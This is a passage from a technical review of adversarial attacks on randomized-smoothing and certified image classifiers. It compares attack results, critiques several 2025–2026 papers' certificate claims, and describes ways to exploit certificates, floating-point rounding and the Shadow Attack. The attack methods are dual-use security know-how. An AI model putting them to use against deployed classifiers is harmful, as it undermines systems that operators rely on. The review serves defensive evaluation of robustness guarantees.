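In the earlier linear example, the boundary is 1.5 from the input. Smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, and with exact vote shares the certified radius equals the true distance. If the attack moves 5% too far on its first step and 5% too little on its second, it first moves 1.575, which is 0.075 past the boundary. It then moves back by 95% of that 0.075 and ends about 1.504 from the input. On a real network the certified radii are shorter than the true distances, so the attack needs more steps. The attack also limits the size of each step. After its first success it never switches to a different wrong label, so it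 can miss a closer adversarial example of another class.

Cullen and colleagues report that the attack found smaller perturbations 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation by more than 10%. The table gives their results for smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The "smallest" column is the share of attacked images on which the method found the smallest perturbation of all the methods, including AutoAttack and DeepFool where these were run. The last three columns are medians, and the distances cover successful attacks only.

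| Dataset | Attack | Success | Smallest | L2 distance | Excess over certified radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certification-aware | 90% | 73% | 2.02 | 82% | 0.34 |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 19% | 2.17 | 96% | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 93% | 7% | 5.46 | 364% | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Certification-aware | 91% | 87% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 4% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
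| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 5% | 3.13 | 432% | 3.18 |
| ImageNet | Certification-aware | 63% | 84% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 13% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 0% | 33.22 | 4,747% | 26.71 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attack found adversarial examples somewhat closer to the original images than PGD did, and it ran much faster. The ImageNet distances are harder to compare because the new attack failed on more than a third of the images. With σ = 1.0, it succeeded on only 52% of the images, compared with 91% for PGD.

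The Carlini–Wagner results are weak evidence of how well the attack performs in its usual form. Cullen and colleagues applied it to the vote shares, which is the right target, but in each experiment they used one weight c for all images, chosen from seven values, instead of searching for c for each image. This may explain much of the gap between Carlini–Wagner and PGD.

On CIFAR-10, the median successful attack ended 56% beyond the certified radius. The smoothed classifier's minimum distortion for these images therefore lies in a fairly narrow range between the certified radius and the attack distance. By contrast, in Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the average Carlini–Wagner L2 distance was 12 to 19 times the average Fast-Lin certificate. But the range isn't always so narrow for smoothed classifiers. When Cullen and colleagues attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network trained with MACER,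 a method meant to increase certified radii, the certified radii were about a tenth as large as before, and the median attack distance exceeded them by more than 2,300%.

### Should certificates be public?

The certification-aware attack doesn't break any certificate, because all its adversarial examples lie outside the certified radius of the original image. Cullen and colleagues still conclude that operators should keep certificates confidential. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, since anyone who knows σ can recompute the radius from the vote shares. The attack also sometimes worked well when its estimate of σ was 50% too high. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only the predicted label. The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) also proposes restricting certificates to people with trusted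 access to the model.

The experiments support this advice only in part. All the attacks in the comparison had access to gradients and vote shares, so the results show how much certificates help an attacker but don't measure how much hiding them would protect an operator. An attacker with a copy of the network can also compute the certificates directly, so secrecy can matter only when the attacker has no copy. Cullen and colleagues left tests of the label-only defence to future work, and an attacker without a copy could still train a substitute network and attack that instead.

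### Cheaper certificates and their assumptions

Using fewer noisy copies is the simplest way to reduce the computation that smoothing needs. It shortens the certified radii but keeps the guarantee for each image. Two methods from 2026 save much more computation by changing the guarantee or adding an approximation.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with ProxC, a test that takes little compute. For example, the test might accept a prediction if the network's highest probability on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on unlabelled images so that at most a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%, will pass the test even though a perturbation has changed their predicted label.

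The calibration images are clean, while future inputs may be perturbed, so the method needs a safety margin. It gets one from the same Gaussian argument as Cohen's radius. For a limit of 5%, a perturbation radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the error rate on noisy calibration images must be no more than

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - 0.14/0.5\big) \approx 2.7\% .$$

On ImageNet with these settings, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of predictions and used 2,000 network runs per image, 50 for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. ProxC accepted 56.11% with 51 runs, only one of them for the test. A second version, which runs the full certificate whenever the one-run test rejects an image, accepted 72.35% and used 829 runs on average. The radius of 0.14 is small, and at σ = 0.5 an ordinary certificate of that size requires only 61% of the votes.

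The 5% in ProxC and the 0.1% in Cohen's procedure measure different risks. Cohen's 0.1% applies to each image separately and depends only on the random noise. ProxC's 5% is a marginal guarantee, meaning an average over images, calibration sets and noise, so the errors could all fall on one class, or on one image that passes the test nearly every time. The guarantee also assumes that the clean versions of future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. This holds if the attacker only perturbs the images that arrive, but may not if the attacker chooses which image to submit.

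Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, keep a separate radius for each image but estimate the vote without running the network on noisy copies. They treat the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise, which makes the logits approximately Gaussian. They then convert this Gaussian into a distribution over class probabilities and use samples from it to compute a confidence bound on p_A. They report that this reduced the computation needed for each certificate by nearly a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The method also doesn't require training the base network on noisy images.

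Lin and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as formally valid and offer a theoretical justification. But the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. Cohen's theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's vote share, so the radius is safe only if the approximation doesn't overestimate that share. The linear step assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28. Drawing more samples can't correct an error in this step. Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. If the fast method gives a clearly larger radius than 100,000 real noisy copies give for the same network and σ, and the limit of 3.8σ doesn't explain the difference, the approximation has probably overestimated the vote share.

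## What attacks still test once a certificate exists

As of April 2026, the top network in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. This very large network was trained with 300 million synthetic images and labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Only one network in the ranking has a stated certified accuracy, which is 32.24%. It has five layers, dates from 2020 and was trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval and linear bounds. Later networks have higher certified accuracy, but it is still far below the best accuracy under attack.

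### Attacked and certified accuracy side by side

The table puts these figures next to results for L2. The two numbers in each row belong to different networks.

| CIFAR-10 norm and radius | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71%, WideResNet-94-16 (RobustBench) | 32.24%, CROWN-IBP network (RobustBench) |
| L2, 0.5 | 77.1%, Rade's L2-trained network (Scionis and colleagues) | 58%, smoothed network (Salman and colleagues) |

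Only the 73.71% comes from the top of a current ranking, so the other three figures aren't necessarily records.

Even this comparison isn't possible on ImageNet, because attackers and certifiers usually work in different norms. In 2024, the best ImageNet networks kept just under 60% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. The main certificates at this scale come from smoothing and hold in L2, where Salman and colleagues reached 56% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

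In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that their defence, HyCAS, surpasses the leading certified defences. At an L2 radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy is 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.6% on ImageNet. However, Salman and colleagues had already reported slightly higher figures for both datasets in 2019.

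The comparison with ordinary smoothing also looks wrong. For σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, Dhar and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues had reported 49% at 0.5. The baseline's results seem to be listed at half their actual radii.

### Where the gap comes from

For a single network, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy has two parts. If ρ is the true robust accuracy,

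$$\rho_{\text{attack}} - \rho_{\text{certified}} = (\rho_{\text{attack}} - \rho) + (\rho - \rho_{\text{certified}}) .$$

The first bracket is the share of images that have an adversarial example the attack didn't find. The second is the share that are robust but can't be certified because the proof is too loose.

Both parts are small for the CROWN-IBP network. RobustBench lists its accuracy under attack as 32.64%, 0.4 points above its certified accuracy, so about four in every thousand images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

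The full gap between the two networks in the L-infinity row is 41.47 points. The CROWN-IBP network accounts for 0.40 of these, and the other 41.07 are the difference between the two networks under the same kind of attack. Much of that difference is accuracy given up to make a network provable. The CROWN-IBP network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy can't exceed that. Some of the difference also arises because the CROWN-IBP network is much smaller and was trained on far less data.

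More data and larger networks have helped adversarial training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 70.69% at the same radius using only generated images, 4.58 points above the previous best. RobustBench lists a smaller network from the same paper, trained on 20 million generated images instead of 50 million, at 67.31%.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared training methods on networks of the same design, which removes the effect of size. On Tiny ImageNet, the best certified method had an error rate up to 35 points higher than adversarial training on unaltered images and up to 20 points higher under attack. The certified methods they studied didn't scale to full ImageNet.

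How far certified training fell behind adversarial training also depended on how close together the classes were. De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested this on artificial data with each class on its own sphere, one inside the other. As they moved the spheres closer together, COAP fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 30 points on unaltered data and 35 under attack. They attribute this to certified training guarding against a larger set of outputs than the perturbation ball can produce, an excess that there is less room for when the classes are close.

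It is still unclear how many images the attack missed on the large network, which has no certificates. RobustBench gives some indication by listing, next to each AutoAttack result, the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. The two figures are identical for 83 of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries and differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11. This is reassuring, although the figures may match only because nobody has tried a stronger attack.

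The other five entries show that AutoAttack can rank networks in the wrong order. One defence adds an operation to the 73.71% network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, the modified network's accuracy was 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. When attackers computed gradients with a smoother substitute for the operation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original. For another network with the same addition, accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original's 71.07%. A third defence dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial examples from the network it was built on.

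### Attacks as a check on proofs

An adversarial example inside a certified ball proves that the certificate is wrong. A certified accuracy above the attacked accuracy also reveals an error if both refer to the same network, images, norm and radius.

HyCAS is a case where such a test would be useful. It averages the network's logits over the network's internal randomness and certifies a radius equal to the gap between the top two, divided by 4. This is valid if the network never stretches L2 distances by more than a factor of 2. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of layers has this property and state that any stack of blocks has it too. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because two blocks in a row can stretch distances by a factor of up to 4, and ten by up to 1,024, unless something else limits them. If the true factor for the network were 4, the argument would support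 only half the stated radius. An L2 attack inside the certified balls might expose such an error.

For randomized smoothing, a wrong vote inside the certified ball isn't enough to refute a certificate, because the guarantee is about the vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. A true class that would get 52% of an infinite vote between two classes still gets less than half the votes in about 31% of samples of 100. The attacker needs enough noisy copies to show that the true class would lose its lead in the infinite vote too. Even then, Cohen's procedure allows a 0.1% chance of error for each image, so one failure among thousands of certificates doesn't mean the method is faulty.

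Rounding is a subtler source of error. Proofs usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. Researchers have exploited this difference to defeat guarantees from both exact verifiers and randomized smoothing.

A verifier that adds numbers in a different order from the deployed network can calculate a different margin, because the order affects rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme values, but someone who submits a network for certification could put them there deliberately.

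An attacker who can't change the network can look for an image whose lowest margin in the ball is barely positive, such as 0.0000001. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so logits of that size can't differ by such a small margin. The real network may therefore produce a tie or the wrong label at the point where the verifier found the minimum. A verifier can avoid certifying such images by requiring the margin to exceed a bound on the total rounding error.

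In smoothing, rounding can reveal which image the noise was added to. Suppose a computer draws noise only in steps of 0.01. The third decimal digit is then always 0 in noisy copies of a pixel with intensity 0.300, and always 5 in those of a pixel with intensity 0.305. A base network that used only this digit could label every copy of the first image "cat" and every copy of the second "dog". Both votes would be unanimous, so both images would get the largest possible radius, although they are only 0.005 apart. Real noise has much finer steps, and a network trained in the usual way probably won't depend on them, but Cohen's theorem covers every base network only if the noise is truly Gaussian.

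Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out that differential privacy, which adds noise to published results to protect individuals, went through a similar stage, when work on practical systems led researchers to study rounding problems and floating-point attacks. For certificates, they recommend a shared, open library modelled on the OpenDP project, with rigorous checks of both code and proofs.

An ordinary attack can expose a false proof only if it finds the counterexample, and PGD missed up to 43% of the breakable images in Tjeng and colleagues' tests. Test designers can avoid this problem by planting a counterexample. They build a network that misclassifies a known point in the ball, and they make that point hard for gradient attacks to find. If a verifier then reports a proof, it is certainly wrong, and the designers can show the error by producing the point. One benchmark in the 2026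 verification competition tests verifiers this way. Such a test can reveal a bug, but passing it doesn't prove that a verifier is correct on other networks.

### Certified mistakes

A correct certificate can also belong to a wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes large, smooth changes to an image until a certified classifier mislabels it and issues a certificate for the wrong label. For each wrong label ȳ, the attack minimises

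$$L(x+\delta, \bar y) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, \mathrm{TV}(\delta) + \lambda_s\, \mathrm{Dissim}(\delta),$$

and it keeps the best result. L is low when the classifier assigns ȳ with a strong certificate. The other terms are penalties with fixed weights λ:

- C limits the average change in each colour channel.
- TV, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels in the perturbation, so it favours smooth changes.
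- Dissim grows when the red, green and blue changes differ, so it favours lightening or darkening over changes of colour.

This is a weighted sum like Carlini and Wagner's, but it penalises visible features instead of distance. For instance, raising every intensity in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 gives an L2 distortion of 2.8, more than five times the usual radius of 0.5. The perturbation has no total variation and no colour difference, so only C penalises it.

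Against randomized smoothing, the loss L is the cross-entropy for the wrong label, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, which helps the attack because a larger majority for the wrong label gives a larger certified radius. The table compares the average certified radius for unaltered images with the average for the attack's images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack |
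|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. A version that changed all three colours equally succeeded on 98.5%. Ghiasi and colleagues say their images received larger average radii than natural ones, but this isn't true for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, possibly because they tried only ten target classes there to save computation. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Salman and colleagues' method, the average radius was 0.65 for the attack's images and 0.60 for unaltered ones.

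These results are consistent with Cohen's theorem. If an image has a certified radius of 0.47 for "cat" and its altered version has one of 0.65 for "dog", the two balls can't overlap, so the images must be at least 1.12 apart. The attack works because the perturbation is larger than the original image's certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible, but they support this with sample pictures rather than tests on viewers.

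They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, using the certified training loss as L. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the attack produced a certified but incorrect label for about 33% of images on average in both groups of networks. The networks gave correct, certified labels to only 28% to 29% of unaltered images. At 2/255, the text gives a success rate of roughly 15%, but the accompanying table implies 46% for the smaller networks and 50% for the larger ones.

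These percentages may overstate what the attack achieved. The paper counts any mislabelled image with a certificate as a success, and its definition doesn't exclude images that the network mislabelled before the attack. The CROWN-IBP network in RobustBench mislabels 55% of unaltered images at this radius setting, so many of the counted successes could be images it already mislabelled.

### When the attack and the certificate use different norms

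*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) examines attacks and certificates together in network intrusion detection. The classifiers are language models that read a text description of network traffic and decide whether it is normal or part of an attack. Li adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes, so the certificate covers L2 changes to those features.

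The experiment tested the classifiers with L-infinity attacks built for a different model. In the table, "resisted" is the percentage of correctly classified samples whose classification the attack failed to change. The last column gives certified accuracy at an L2 radius numerically equal to the L-infinity budget.

| Dataset | Attack budget, L-infinity | Resisted | Certified accuracy, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
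| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 100.0% | 70.0% |

Resistance to the attack is higher than certified accuracy in every row, as it would be for a valid certificate. But Li calls this only a consistency check, because the two columns cover different perturbations, and resistance is a share of the samples that the model classified correctly, while certified accuracy is a share of all samples. The attack may also be weak, since it did worse with the larger budget on HIKARI-2021.

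A proper comparison requires converting the norm. CIC-IDS-2018 has 14 features that the attacker can set, so an L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows an L2 change of up to 0.05 × √14 = 0.187. At that radius, the first row's certified accuracy is 55.0%, down from 67.5%. The smoothed model classified about 79% of all samples correctly without an attack, and 91.4% of those is about 72% of all samples. The true robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.05 is therefore roughly between 55% and 72%.

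No such range exists for the budget of 0.15, which allows L2 changes of up to 0.56. Li used only 200 noisy copies per sample, so with σ = 0.25 no certified radius can exceed about 0.46.

The ball also excludes some changes that are easy to make. Several of the 14 features are flags with a value of 0 or 1. Flipping one changes the input by 1 in L2, far more than any certified radius at this noise level. Li classifies these flags as directly under the attacker's control, so an attacker has no reason to stay inside the ball. Li treats the certificate as conservative because no change within the certified radius can flip a flag, but this reasoning only covers changes inside the ball.

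### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label whether or not the current label is correct. Researchers running a benchmark know the true labels and count only correct predictions, but an operator doesn't know them and can't use a certificate to distinguish an unaltered image from a successful attack.

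They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the votes. With σ = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of 0.34, no matter how often the label is wrong. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on.

They also fear that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other protections. An L2 or L-infinity certificate usually doesn't cover rotations or shifts of an image, and it doesn't cover attacks that tamper with training or steal the model. Even within its norm, a certified radius may be too small to cover every change that people can't see. They call the possible result "security theater". This risk is plausible, but the studies of user expectations they cite are about differential privacy and don't show how operators of certified classifiers behave.

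The position paper acknowledges the counterargument that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. Suppose the classifier labels an image "cat" with a valid certified radius of 0.5, and an attacker could have changed the image by at most 0.5. The original must then lie inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have labelled it "cat" too. The operator still doesn't know whether someone altered the image or whether "cat" is correct, but does know that no alteration of this size changed the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues' conclusion suggests that the operator learns less than this, although they accept the underlying guarantee for attackers with a known limit.

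The Shadow Attack gets around this guarantee by making larger changes, so the guarantee is useful only if something limits how much the attacker can change the image. An operator who can't justify assuming such a limit can still use certified accuracy to compare networks, but shouldn't treat a certificate on an incoming image as evidence that its label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues recommend treating certificates as one part of an organisation's risk management, alongside other screening and human checks.
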